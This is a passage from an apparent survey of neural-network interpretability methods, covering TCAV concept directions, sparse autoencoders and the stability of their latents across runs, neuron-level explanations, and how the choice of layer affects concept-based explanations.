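S_C(x) = ∇g(a) · v_C = Σ_i (∂g/∂a_i) · v_C,i.

In the linear Labrador example, the gradients were 1.5 for the ear, 0.5 for the snout and −2 for the whiskers. If labelled pictures of dog faces gave the direction (0.8, 0.6, 0), the directional derivative would be (1.5 × 0.8) + (0.5 × 0.6) = 1.5. A step of length 0.1 towards "dog face" would raise the Labrador score by 0.15.

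The TCAV score for a class is the share of its images for which S_C(x) is positive. If 90 of 100 zebra photographs have a positive value for stripes, the score is 0.9. Any set of pictures gives a direction, which may be meaningless, so Kim and colleagues repeated the procedure with different random pictures and used a statistical test to discard concepts with inconsistent scores.

TCAV's main advantage is that its variables have meanings from the start, because a person chose the concept and the examples. Its score is less useful for explaining a single prediction. The directional derivative measures how sensitive the output is to a concept, and for the concept "striped" it can be positive even when the picture has no stripes. The score also counts only signs, so a concept with a tiny positive effect on every image gets the maximum score of 1.

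The examples can also skew the direction. If the striped pictures are mostly brighter than the random ones, the direction will partly stand for brightness. Even if the direction is correct, the network may not use it, which is the general objection to reading concepts off a layer with a classifier. Mueller and colleagues therefore recommend following up with an intervention. Ravfogel and colleagues, for example, removed a concept by subtracting the part of the activation vector a that lies along the concept's direction v. If v has length 1, this replaces a with a − (a · v)v. They could then train a new classifier and repeat the step until no linear classifier could find the concept.

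Some concepts need more than one direction. For example, language models represent the days of the week as points around a circle, which takes two dimensions. Some methods look for a plane or larger subspace that corresponds to a variable, but Mueller and colleagues note that the researcher usually has to supply a hypothesis about how the network performs the task.

The hypothesis can be wrong in ways that are hard to foresee. Li and colleagues studied a network trained on the board game Othello and assumed that it recorded which squares held black and white pieces. Nanda and colleagues later found that it recorded "my pieces" and "the opponent's pieces", so the label for each colour switches every turn. A researcher who collects examples only for the concepts she expects can miss the ones the network uses.

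### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to find all the directions at once, without labels. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe the standard design. An encoder turns the activation vector a into a longer list of latents z, and a decoder uses the latents to rebuild the vector:

z = σ(W_enc a + b_enc)

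â = W_dec z + b_dec

The function σ makes every latent zero or positive, and most of them exactly zero. Each latent has its own column in W_dec, which is the direction it adds to the rebuilt vector â. Training adjusts both matrices and both constants to minimise

‖a − â‖² + λ · S(z).

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalizes using too many latents. In the original version, S(z) is the sum of the latents' activations, and λ sets the penalty's weight.

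In the three-concept example, suppose the dictionary contains the snout, leaf and wheel directions and the activation vector is (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could rebuild this vector exactly with the wheel at strength 1, or with the snout at 0.6 and the leaf at 0.8. The penalty is λ for the wheel and 1.4λ for the snout and leaf, so training favours the wheel. The wheel is the right answer if inputs usually contain few concepts, but not if this image shows both a snout and a leaf.

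Newer versions replace the penalty because it also pushes the useful latents towards zero. TopK autoencoders keep the k largest latents for each input and set the rest to zero. BatchTopK averages that limit over a batch of inputs, so a complicated input can use more latents than a simple one. JumpReLU gives every latent a learned threshold below which it stays off. These differences affect which latents an autoencoder learns.

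Researchers name the latents after training, usually by giving a language model some texts on which a latent is active and asking what the texts have in common. Earlier work found latents for DNA sequences and legal terminology. The latents can then serve as variables, just as neurons can. To intervene on a latent, a researcher changes its activation, multiplies the change by the latent's decoder direction, and adds the result to the network's own activation vector.

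An autoencoder doesn't rebuild the activations perfectly, so some of the network's computation is in the error a − â, which has no description. Arora and colleagues add this error to the explanation as another variable when its attribution is large enough. Another problem is absorption, in which a specific latent is active in place of a general one in some cases. A latent for words that start with L, for example, may stay off for "lion" because "lion" has its own latent. A reader would then wrongly conclude that the network had not detected the first letter. Mueller and colleagues point out that training an autoencoder involves no interventions, so we can't assume that a latent affects the prediction without testing it.

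The table compares the candidate variables for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. At each token position, every layer of the model reads from and adds to a vector of 768 activations called the residual stream.

| Variable | Number available at one layer | Native or learned | What the researcher supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layer | 1 | Native | Nothing |
| Single neuron | 768 | Native | Nothing |
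| Set of neurons | 2⁷⁶⁸, or about 10²³¹ | Native | A way to narrow the search |
| Factorised group | As many as the user requests | Learned | The number of groups |
| Concept direction | Unlimited | Learned | Labelled examples |
| Autoencoder latent | 768 to 98,304 in the experiments of Leask and colleagues | Learned | Dictionary size and sparsity |

### Is there one correct set of latents?

Many researchers hoped that a large enough autoencoder would recover the features the network uses. Leask and colleagues call such a set of features canonical and require it to be unique, complete and atomic (no feature can be divided into smaller ones). They tested completeness and atomicity.

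"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests whether an autoencoder's dictionary of latents is complete by comparing autoencoders of different sizes. Its method, called stitching, copies a latent from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one and measures the change in reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent has added information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it rises, the smaller dictionary already had that information and the copied latent duplicates it.

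The result depended largely on cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 when they are the same and 0 when they are perpendicular. Latents with a similarity below 0.7 to everything in the smaller dictionary tended to reduce the error. Of the 1,536 latents in the larger dictionary, 657 had no close match among the 768 in the smaller one. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure". On texts where it was active, the larger autoencoder's error was 0.29 higher than on other texts, and the smaller one's was 0.59 higher. The smaller dictionary was therefore missing some features.

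Larger dictionaries are more complete, but their latents may be less atomic. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can describe every coloured shape with six latents, using two at a time. A larger one can have a latent for each of the nine combinations, such as "blue square", and use only one at a time. The sparsity penalty favours the larger dictionary, even though it contains no new information.

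To look for such combinations, they trained a second, "meta" autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first. It learned to rebuild each of the 49,152 directions from about four entries in a dictionary of 2,304. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into components that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. In a test on 1,000 latents, a language model read descriptions of a latent's components and tried to pick that latent from five options. It chose correctly 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

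The components explained only 55 percent of the variance in the directions, so the Einstein latent is not simply the sum of its parts. Still, the experiment shows that many latents can be divided further into parts that people recognise. Leask and colleagues studied two language models, did not study very large autoencoders, and left open whether a canonical set exists.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether two autoencoders trained on the same data learn the same latents. They trained both, each with 32,768 latents, on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, using the same data in the same order but different random initial weights. They then paired each latent in one with a latent in the other to maximize the average similarity. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder directions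 and matching by decoder directions gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

By this standard, the two autoencoders shared 42 percent of their latents. For Llama 3 8B, a larger model, two autoencoders with 131,000 latents each shared only 30 percent. Training more autoencoders slowly reduced the number of unmatched latents. With nine trained on Pythia, about 35 percent of an average autoencoder's latents still appeared in none of the other eight.

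Descriptions of the unmatched latents predicted their activations less well on average than descriptions of the shared latents did, but some did very well, so the unmatched latents were not all noise. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1. Someone who trained only the other autoencoder would have missed this latent.

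In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2. They counted a latent as stable if it reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5 percent. About 52 percent were stable and 10 percent unstable. The average latent had a 75 percent chance of reappearing in another run, compared with 42 percent for Pythia. Some of the difference may come from the model, the type of layer and the smaller dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues also defined a match more loosely, by comparing only decoder directions.

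Their main result was that the unstable latents mattered much less than the stable ones. They were active less than half as often and mostly responded to superficial things such as punctuation or word fragments. The team removed four unstable latents for every stable one to compensate for the difference in frequency, but removing the unstable ones still did far less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's next-word prediction.

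The individual directions of the unstable latents changed between runs, but together they occupied much the same part of activation space. Similarly, two people can choose different pairs of axes for a plane and describe the same points. Gerasimov and colleagues created artificial data in which 20 of 100 features lay in one plane. The autoencoders found the other 80 features almost every time, but a feature in the plane had only about a 25 percent chance of reappearing. Features that share a plane can therefore produce unstable latents, though the team doesn't claim that this explains all the unstable latents in real models.

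Stability also depended on the type of autoencoder. With the original sparsity penalty, fewer than 1 percent of latents were unstable, but these autoencoders reconstructed the activations less accurately than TopK autoencoders at a similar level of sparsity. More training helped only up to a point, and about 8 percent of the TopK latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the amount of data instead of the initial weights. They trained autoencoders on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with a version trained on 500 million. The table gives their results for one layer of Gemma 2 2B, under the same strict definition of a shared latent that Paulo and Belrose used.

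| Training tokens | Latents shared with the 500-million version, BatchTopK | Latents shared with the 500-million version, original penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

At 5 million tokens, the BatchTopK dictionaries had almost no strictly matching latents, yet their reconstruction was close to that of the 500-million-token version. Two autoencoders can therefore preserve nearly the same information while dividing it differently among their latents. A looser test, which required only that the encoder and decoder directions lead to the same partner, gave 67 percent agreement at 5 million tokens. But such partners can have unrelated meanings. In one pair, one latent's description was about cancer and other medical topics, and its partner's was about mathematical expressions and code.

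The looser figure may overstate the agreement for another reason. In two of the three pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print as examples, both latents have the same index, which is very unlikely by chance in dictionaries of this size. The autoencoders probably started from the same weights, which may explain some of the agreement.

### Known features and random baselines

The comparisons so far show whether autoencoders agree with one another, but not whether any of them is right, because nobody knows the true features of a language model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by generating 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as the true features. They added up about 20 of these at a time to produce artificial activations, then trained four types of autoencoder on them, each with 3,200 latents and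 a target of 20 active ones to match the data.

A feature counted as found if some latent had a similarity above 0.8 to it. When all the features were equally common, TopK found 99.9 percent of them. The other three types explained about 67 percent of the variance but found almost none of the features. BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200. In a more realistic version, with some features much more common than others, all four types explained about 71 percent of the variance. TopK found 43 percent of the features and the others found 7 to 9 percent, almost all of them among the most common.

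The artificial data is limited because its features are random and independent, unlike the concepts in a language model. But it shows that an autoencoder can explain most of the variance with the wrong directions, even when the data is built with superposition. TopK succeeded in the simpler case, so this failure isn't inevitable.

Korznikov and colleagues then used real activations, mainly from Gemma 2 2B, to compare ordinary autoencoders with versions that could not fully learn. In one version, the decoder directions were random and fixed. In a second, they could change, but their similarity to their random starting directions had to stay at least 0.8. In a third, the encoder was random and fixed. If the standard tests measured whether the latents were meaningful, the ordinary autoencoders should have scored much higher.

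The restricted versions scored close to the ordinary ones on three measures. On a scale from 0 to 1, the descriptions of their latents scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary versions. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 for finding a known concept in a few latents, and 0.73 against 0.72 for changing one fact in the model without disturbing others. They explained 79 percent of the variance, compared with 85 percent for the ordinary versions.

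These baselines are only partly random, because each version left part of the autoencoder free to learn. In the second one, the space has thousands of dimensions, so a direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still learn a substantial amount, reaching a similarity of about 0.6 to almost any other direction. The results therefore don't prove that ordinary latents are arbitrary, but they do show that good scores on these tests are weak evidence that the latents are the network's own features.

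Gerasimov and colleagues found that the stability of latents from one run to the next does separate the two cases. They trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 whose weights were still random. The latents could still get high scores for their descriptions, but very few of them were stable.

### The argument for a single set

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue that a correct set of features may exist despite the differences between autoencoders. They start from the same kind of sum as the superposition hypothesis and assume that a fixed dictionary of M features describes every activation vector exactly, using at most K features at a time.

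They prove that if the features occur in enough different combinations and strengths, this dictionary is the only efficient one. No other dictionary can describe every vector exactly with fewer than K features at a time, and a dictionary with fewer than M entries must sometimes use at least 2K entries at a time.

Their informal example is a person who sees a tree beside a pavement every day and invents one word for the two together. The word shortens her descriptions until she has to describe a tree on its own. Then she needs the new word plus another to cancel the pavement, which is no shorter than having a word for each.

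The theorem is compatible with the example of the nine coloured shapes, where a dictionary of combinations used fewer latents at a time, because the two rest on different assumptions. In the example, "blue" and "square" are each either present or absent, so one "blue square" direction represents the combination perfectly. The theorem assumes that features can vary independently in strength, in which case a single direction cannot represent a shape that is very square and slightly blue. Whether there is one correct dictionary therefore depends partly on how the features of real networks vary, which the proof does not establish.

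Peng and colleagues derived predictions from a second theorem, which concerns dictionaries that are too small. With the right level of sparsity, a small autoencoder should learn the most common features, and a larger one should learn these and also rarer ones. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector representing its meaning. About 70 percent of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 latents had a match in all five larger sizes. Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 percent of their features. For principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variation, the overlap was mostly zero and never above 15 percent.

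The theory also predicts that a general feature that splits into specific ones in a larger dictionary will return when the dictionary grows further. Peng and colleagues looked at three hierarchies, one of them geographical, and found cases of this. At every level of all three, recovery was best in one of the two largest dictionaries. General features lost in medium-sized dictionaries may therefore return in larger ones.

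This is better evidence for a common core of features than for a complete correct set. About 30 percent of the features in the smaller dictionaries did not persist, and features could persist for reasons other than the one the theory gives. The tests also used the final vectors of embedding models, and a text-generating model's hidden layers may behave differently. The results still fit those of Gerasimov and colleagues, who found a large group of stable latents that carried most of the information.

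### Choosing variables for a purpose

An explanation may not need a unique set of variables. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the latents are best viewed as one useful way to divide up the activations, rather than a list of what the network truly uses. Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and choose the one that works best for their task. A small dictionary may be enough to show that a text is about science, while a question about one chemical element may need a much larger one.

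Mueller and colleagues extend this to the other kinds of variable. They suggest autoencoder latents or similar directions for someone who wants to explain a behaviour without knowing in advance how the network produces it. Someone with a definite hypothesis can look for the subspace that corresponds to each of its variables. Neurons or whole layers may be enough for finding where something happens.

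This reply works well for explaining a single prediction. If two autoencoders describe the same prediction with different latents, both descriptions can be accurate, just as a location can have different coordinates on two maps. An explanation must correctly predict how changing its chosen variables changes the output, and a researcher can test that without assuming that the variables are unique.

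A single dictionary of latents works less well for claims about everything a network contains. Paulo and Belrose mention the hope that a list of all a model's features could help establish that it will never lie. But if a third of the latents in one dictionary appear in none of eight others, failing to find a deception latent in one dictionary is poor evidence that the model has no such feature. Saying that a network "has an Einstein feature" is also risky when the dictionary comes from only one training run.

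Ghosh and colleagues recommend checking whether latents are reproducible when making claims about individual ones. Gerasimov and colleagues built new dictionaries from the latents that reappeared most often across runs. After brief additional training, these dictionaries reconstructed the activations almost as well as an ordinary autoencoder. The method requires training several autoencoders first, but a modest number was enough.

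### The return to single neurons

If learned variables have these problems, the network's own neurons become more attractive, because they don't depend on a second training run and leave no reconstruction error. Researchers had largely set neurons aside because neuron-based explanations seemed to need too many of them. Mueller and colleagues cite a finding by Marks and colleagues that switching off autoencoder latents was significantly more effective than switching off neurons.

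Arora and colleagues argue that such comparisons used the wrong variables. Each layer of a language model contains a block called an MLP. It computes a long list of neuron activations, applies a nonlinear function to each one separately, and mixes the results into a shorter vector that it adds to the residual stream. Earlier comparisons treated the entries of this shorter vector as neurons. Each entry mixes the activations of all the real neurons, so there is little reason to expect it to mean anything by itself.

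For the choice between singular and plural verbs in Llama 3.1 8B, switching to the activations before the mixing step reduced the number of variables needed by a factor of about 100. Somewhat fewer autoencoder latents were still needed, but this remaining difference disappeared when Arora and colleagues replaced integrated gradients with RelP, the attribution method that found about 200 sufficient neurons. They also report supporting evidence from two Gemma models.

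They also tested neurons on questions that take two steps, such as the capital of the state that contains Dallas. For this question, the method selected 257 neurons. The team sorted the 23 with especially meaningful descriptions into six groups, including "Texas", "capital" and "say Austin". They then strengthened, weakened or reversed each group's activations, which changed the model's first choice of answer for every group except "state". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states.

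A single neuron had a similar effect across 50 such questions. Adjusting its activation switched the model's preferred answer from the capital to the state in most cases. The neuron's automatically generated description was the word "is" in references to state capitals. Neurons, like latents, can therefore reveal an intermediate step in a model's reasoning.

These results show that a small number of neurons can be enough, but they don't show that each neuron has one meaning. The 23 neurons in the Dallas example are less than a tenth of those selected, and the team chose them because their descriptions made sense. Arora and colleagues accept that a reasonably complete set still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that neurons need better descriptions and grouping. The subject-verb agreement task is also simple and uses sentences built from templates.

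The case for using neurons also depends on the part of the network. Inside an MLP, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so individual activations have a special role. The residual stream has no such function, and each of its 768 or more activations is a sum of what many components have added. Researchers explaining a prediction there have more reason to use concept directions or autoencoder latents.

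## Which layer should the explanation use?

The choice of layer determines how the network's computation f(x) = g(h(x)) is split between h, which computes the variables from the input, and g, which computes the prediction from the variables. If the layer is near the input, most of the computation happens in g and remains unexplained. If it is near the output, g is short, and the variables may be little more than a restatement of the prediction.

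Neither the input nor the output is a useful layer for the explanation. At the input, h does nothing and g is the whole network, so all of it is still left to explain. At the output, the variables are the class scores and g has nothing left to compute, so the explanation is that the network predicted "Labrador" because the Labrador score was the highest. This is precise and easy to understand, but it doesn't explain why that score was the highest.

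For example, a network could output 1 when exactly one of the two animals in a picture is a dog. An early layer would have one variable for a dog on the left and another for a dog on the right. The next layer would have a variable for "at least one dog" and another for "two dogs", and the output would be the first minus the second.

| Picture | Dog on left, dog on right | At least one dog, two dogs | Output |
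|---|---|---|---|
| No dogs | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Dog on the left | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| Dog on the right | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| Two dogs | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0 |

Explanations often use a weighted sum of their variables because people can follow it. No weighted sum of the early variables fits this table. Each dog alone has to raise the output from 0 to 1, so two dogs would give 2 instead of 0. Even if we round the sum to 0 or 1, no choice of weights gets more than three of the four pictures right. With the later variables, weights of 1 and −1 give the right output every time. But the later layer's activations, unlike the early layer's, are the same whether a single dog is on the left or on the right.

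Both layers contain enough information to determine the output. They differ in how simple a rule can compute the output from their variables.

### When a layer contains everything the output depends on

The equation f(x) = g(h(x)) requires the chosen activations to form a complete cut, which means that every path from the input to the output passes through them. In a plain stack of layers, where each layer reads only from the one before it, any whole layer is a complete cut. Parekh, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc (2020), in *A Framework to Learn with Interpretation*, write a network of this kind with l hidden layers as

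f = f_{l+1} ∘ f_l ∘ … ∘ f_1,

where f_k is the computation of layer k and ∘ means that each function acts on the result of the one to its right. We can split this chain after any f_k and lose nothing.

Language models need more care. Nearly all of them are transformers, the type of network that has a residual stream. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, describes the stream as a shared channel whose final vector the model converts into scores for the next token. If r_k(t) is the residual stream at token position t after layer k, then

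r_{k+1}(t) = r_k(t) + u_{k+1}(t),

where u_{k+1}(t) is what layer k+1 adds. This addition depends on the stream at position t and, through the attention mechanism, on the stream at earlier positions. The vectors r_k at all positions together therefore determine everything that happens after layer k. They form a complete cut, but many smaller choices do not.

The output of one component, such as a layer's MLP, gives an incomplete explanation because the rest of the stream bypasses it. Suppose the earlier layers contribute 3 points to the score for "are" and the MLP in layer 10 adds 1. Setting the MLP's output to zero lowers the score from 4 to 3, so the MLP matters, but an explanation through that MLP alone covers only a quarter of the score. The same applies to ResNets, image classifiers in which each block adds its result to its own input. The sum contains everything passed to the next block,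 including the input that the block's result alone leaves out.

In most layers, the vector at a single token position also lacks some of the information needed for the prediction. If a model has to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the vector at the last word of the question may contain nothing about Dallas until a later layer copies that information from the position of "Dallas". The vector at the final position determines the next token on its own only after the last attention step.

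Henry measured concepts at the final position and lists this as a limitation, citing a study of how language models represent harmful requests. In that study, Zhao and colleagues found that models encoded a request's harmfulness at the last token of the instruction and refusal at the last token after the instruction. Someone who looked at only one of these positions could find one concept and miss the other.

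Copying activations between runs on two inputs of equal length, as in the whole-layer experiments, also shows whether a cut is complete. If it is, the altered run will produce exactly the same output as the run that supplied the activations. If the outputs differ, some influence from the altered run's own input must have reached its output by a path outside the cut.

Passing this check doesn't guarantee a good explanation, because reducing the activations to a few variables still loses precision. The amount lost depends on the layer's depth.

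### Precision at different depths

Parekh and colleagues measured the effect of layer depth in ResNet18, a small image classifier, using sketches from ten classes in the QuickDraw collection, including ants, apples and lions. Alongside the classifier, they trained an "interpreter", a small network that computes 24 variables, called attributes, from a hidden layer's activations and predicts the class from a weighted sum of those attributes.

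The interpreter was trained to match the classifier's output while using few attributes for each image and different attributes for different images. Another network was trained to redraw the sketch from the attributes, which encouraged the attributes to represent visible patterns.

The team tried three convolutional layers. Like GoogLeNet's, these layers apply the same detectors at every position. Fidelity here is the percentage of test images on which the interpreter and the classifier agreed. The last column gives the number of attributes whose contribution was more than a fifth of the largest.

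| Layer read by the interpreter | Classifier accuracy | Fidelity | Error in redrawing the sketch | Attributes used per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9th convolutional layer | 85.2% | 78.0% | 0.074 | 1.873 |
| 13th convolutional layer | 85.6% | 85.6% | 0.073 | 1.905 |
| 16th convolutional layer | 86.5% | 96.0% | 0.081 | 1.562 |

Moving from the 9th layer to the 16th reduced the disagreements from 22 percent of images to 4 percent and made the explanations slightly shorter. The redrawn sketches were worst for the 16th layer, which did not surprise Parekh and colleagues because that layer is so close to the output.

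This is an older result from a small network with ten classes. The three rows come from three separately trained networks, because the interpreter and the classifier learned together and could adapt to each other. Classifier accuracy stayed close to the 85.3 percent that ResNet18 reached without an interpreter, so the comparison is reasonably fair. We should also expect the direction of the result, since an interpreter that starts at a later layer has less of the network's computation to imitate.

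Using the output of ResNet18's last block caused a different problem. The interpreter tended to activate a single attribute for each image, and each attribute responded to only one class. An attribute that is active for all lions and nothing else is equivalent to the label "lion". Putting more weight on agreement with the classifier during training had the same effect, and the team had to reduce that weight for QuickDraw. In their main experiments with ResNet18, they used the outputs of the two blocks before the last one.

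Fidelity alone is therefore not enough to choose the layer, because the output would always score highest. Parekh and colleagues recommend starting near the output and moving to an earlier layer if the attributes just duplicate the classes.

### The case for the last hidden layer

Many concept-based methods nevertheless use the last hidden layer. In a typical image classifier, only a weighted sum separates this layer from the class scores:

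score_c = Σ_j w_cj · a_j + b_c

Here w_cj is the weight from variable j to class c, and b_c is a constant. The three attribution methods compared in the linear Labrador example again all give the same result, w_cj · a_j.

The same holds for any variables that add up to the activation vector, such as the latents of a sparse autoencoder, which add up to it except for the reconstruction error. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024), a thesis on vision models, divides concept-based methods into two phases. The first extracts the concepts, and the second implicitly uses attribution methods to estimate their importance. Estimating importance is almost trivial at the last hidden layer.

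Using only the last layer makes the output half of the explanation exact, but it leaves nearly the whole network in the input half. Explaining why a variable in that layer was active can be almost as hard as explaining the prediction. This choice also assumes that every concept worth mentioning still has its own variable in the last layer, but the dog's position in the picture of two animals did not have one.

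Kuroki and Yamasaki (2025) similarly object in *CE-FAM* that contributions calculated just before the final weighted sum leave out concepts present only in lower layers. They also suspect that the higher layers of an image classifier lack information about low-level features.

One method averages each layer's activations over all positions, joins the averages into one long vector, and trains a small network to map that vector into the space where the model CLIP represents both images and text. The method can then score an image for any concept that has a name. It can measure a concept's contribution in any layer by masking the channels most important to the concept, one at a time, and recording how far the class score falls.

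In one example, a ResNet50 mistook an indigo bunting, a blue bird, for a goldfinch. Kuroki and Yamasaki's method gave "yellow" a large negative contribution to the correct label. When they masked the yellow regions, the network classified the bird correctly.

Using all the layers instead of just the last one improved the results only a little. The test measured how well the method could find a named concept in a picture, on a scale where a random region scores 0 and the ideal region scores 1. A score above 0.5 counted as a hit. The hit rate rose from 23.4 percent with the last layer to 24.7 percent with all the layers. With SigLIP, a stronger alternative to CLIP, it rose from 27.4 to 29.5 percent.

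The full method had a hit rate of only 11.4 percent for colours, where the lower layers should help most. An older method that matches each concept to a single channel reached 27.0 percent. These tests measure where a concept appears in the picture, so they don't show whether the concept's calculated contribution is right. Kuroki and Yamasaki acknowledge that nobody has correct values to compare the contributions with.

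### Concepts that form over several layers

For language models, researchers often look for the best layer for each concept, the one where the concept is easiest to detect. Henry argues that a concept forms gradually over a range of layers and that the best layer shows only one point in this process.

To follow the process, Henry used contrasting texts for seven concepts, such as negation, causation and credibility, and ran them through 35 models. For each layer l, Henry calculated a separation score:

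S(l) = ‖m_A − m_B‖ / √(½(v_A + v_B))

Here m_A and m_B are the average activation vectors of the two groups of texts, and v_A and v_B are the total variances within each group. The score is high when the averages are far apart compared with the spread of each group. If the averages are 3 units apart and both groups have a variance of 4, the score is 3/2.

In GPT-2-XL, which has 48 layers, the highest peak was at layer 13 for negation and layer 45 for credibility, so no single layer was best for all the concepts. Many concepts also had more than one peak, with an average of 2.2 regions of separation per concept in each model.

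When a concept had both a shallow and a deep peak, its direction differed between them. The average cosine similarity between the two directions ranged from 0.12 to 0.41 across concepts, compared with about 0.02 for random directions. Henry leaves open whether these are two separate features or one direction that gradually rotates.

A companion paper by Henry, covering 29 models and 17 concepts, compared the direction at the peak with the direction at a later "handoff" layer, just past the end of the region. The handoff layer gave the more precise result in 341 of 493 trials (69 percent). When a control matched the layers for depth, it did so in only 263 trials (53 percent), which was not statistically significant. The first result seemed to support the theory that a concept's direction settles only after the concept has finished forming, but Henry concludes that going deeper helps whether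 or not the direction settles there.

The layer where a concept is easiest to detect may be the wrong place to test its effect. In older models such as GPT-2 and Pythia, a concept's direction persisted through the later layers, so removing it worked about equally well in any of them, and removing it near the end did the least damage to the model's other abilities. Henry had predicted that removing the direction in the middle of its region would suppress the concept with the least damage. In a small test of next-token predictions, removing the direction at its peak did no better than removing it at matched control layers.

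These results come from a single-author preprint whose second version, from August 2026, withdraws several claims made in the first. The preprint confirms none of the seven predictions Henry published before the analysis. The exact peak also depends on the texts. One language model wrote all the texts for the seven concepts. When Henry repeated the analysis on four models with texts from 14 generators, the peaks moved by a median of about 9 percent of the network's depth, which is four or five layers in a 48-layer network. The evidence that concepts extend over many layers is stronger than the evidence for any particular best layer.

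*Explaining Explainability* (2024) reports a similar inconsistency for the concept directions used in TCAV, the method that finds a direction from labelled examples. The paper's test passes a concept's direction from one layer through the network's computation to a later layer, then compares the result with the direction trained there. The two did not match, although they were closer to each other than random directions were. Even directions optimised to be consistent left an error, which suggests no fully consistent pair exists for those layers.

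As a result, TCAV can give contradictory scores for the same concept and class at different layers. Suppose the early direction for "striped" responds to any thin parallel lines, including those on fences, and the later one responds to striped fur. A step in the early direction could lower the zebra score while a step in the later direction raises it. Both TCAV scores would be correct for their own direction, but they would measure different things. *Explaining Explainability* similarly speculates that the directions represent different components of the concept. A claim that a network "uses stripes" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the layer.

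Depth also matters for translating activations into words. The Jacobian lens, one method for doing this, gives readable results in a band of layers.

### Linking variables across layers

A researcher doesn't have to choose a single layer. She can take variables from several layers and show how each set produced the next, which divides one long, unexplained computation into shorter steps. Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, do this for image classifiers with what they call an interlayer concept graph. To build one for ResNet50, they:

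1. Collect 50,000 activation vectors from each layer, taking one position per image and favouring positions that contributed more to the output.
2. Sort each layer's vectors into clusters by repeatedly splitting them, and use the average of each cluster as a concept vector.
3. Write the activation vector at each position of the picture they want to explain as a sum of a few concept vectors plus an error.
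4. Keep the concepts that contributed most to the class score as the nodes of the graph.
5. Calculate how much each concept in one layer contributed to each concept in a later layer, and draw these contributions as arrows.

The last step runs only the part of the network between the two layers, starting from the sum of concept vectors without the error. It measures how closely the resulting activations align with the later concept's direction, giving more weight to positions where that concept was active. Integrated gradients then divide this alignment score among the earlier concepts. Each node in the graph also has example images and heatmaps showing which input pixels contributed to it.

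In the graph for the house finch, a small bird with red plumage, a "red" concept in a low layer contributes to a "bird chest" concept in a higher layer, which supports the label. Red covers little of the picture, and the background is mostly grey. An explanation from a high layer alone might have included the chest but not the colour.

The graphs can also help diagnose mistakes. In one case, the network labelled a tiger cat as a boxer dog. Striped legs and faces in the lower half of the picture led to "tiger cat", while features in the upper half led through a separate chain of concepts to "boxer". In another, an attacker had altered the pixels in a picture of a border collie so that the network labelled it a sea slug. The graph shows a "black-white stripe" concept, normally associated with the dog's fur, combining with a weak "sea-slug wrinkle" concept to produce "sea slug" in a higher layer.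 These two cases were hand-picked, so they don't show how often the method finds the true cause.

Kim and colleagues tested the arrows on 100 images by removing the concepts in an earlier layer in order of their calculated importance. If the order is right, the alignment with the later concept should fall quickly. It fell fastest when they ranked the concepts by integrated gradients, and rose fastest when they added concepts in that order. Sometimes the helpful concepts alone gave a higher alignment than the full set, because other concepts lowered it.

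The graph still leaves out a large part of each layer. With the clustering method, the error was 37 to 69 percent as long as the original vector, depending on the layer. In squared length, the usual measure of reconstruction error, 13 to 47 percent was missing. The sparse autoencoders that the team tried were worse in six of the eight layers. Their errors there were longer than the original vectors, so a vector of zeros would have been a better reconstruction.

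Each arrow is calculated from the picture's actual activations in the earlier layer, so an error in one arrow does not affect the next. But the errors accumulate when someone reads several arrows as a single route from pixels to label. Suppose the concepts shown account for 80 percent of the influence at each step, and the missing parts are unrelated. The house finch graph has six steps from its lowest layer to the classifier, so the whole route would account for 0.8⁶, or about 26 percent. An explanation through a single layer has only two steps, which would account for 64 percent at the same rate, but each step covers much more computation, so 80 percent would be harder to reach.

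The alignment score also measures direction but not strength. An arrow can show that "red" turned the later activations towards "bird chest", but not how strongly "bird chest" became active, which also affects the class score. The team's removal test covers one step at a time, so it can't detect errors that appear only over a whole route. To test a route, a researcher would have to remove "red" in the low layer, let the rest of the network run, and check whether "bird chest" and the house finch score both fall as the graph predicts. The same test applies to attribution graphs, which link variables across the layers of a language model.

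## Can a layer's activations be translated directly into words?

A reader needs a label for a neuron, latent or cluster to understand an explanation that uses it, and someone usually finds that label by looking at examples. Language models allow a more direct approach, because their last step converts activations into words. Researchers have applied that step to earlier layers to get a list of words. They have also trained language models to describe a layer's activations in sentences.

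### The logit lens

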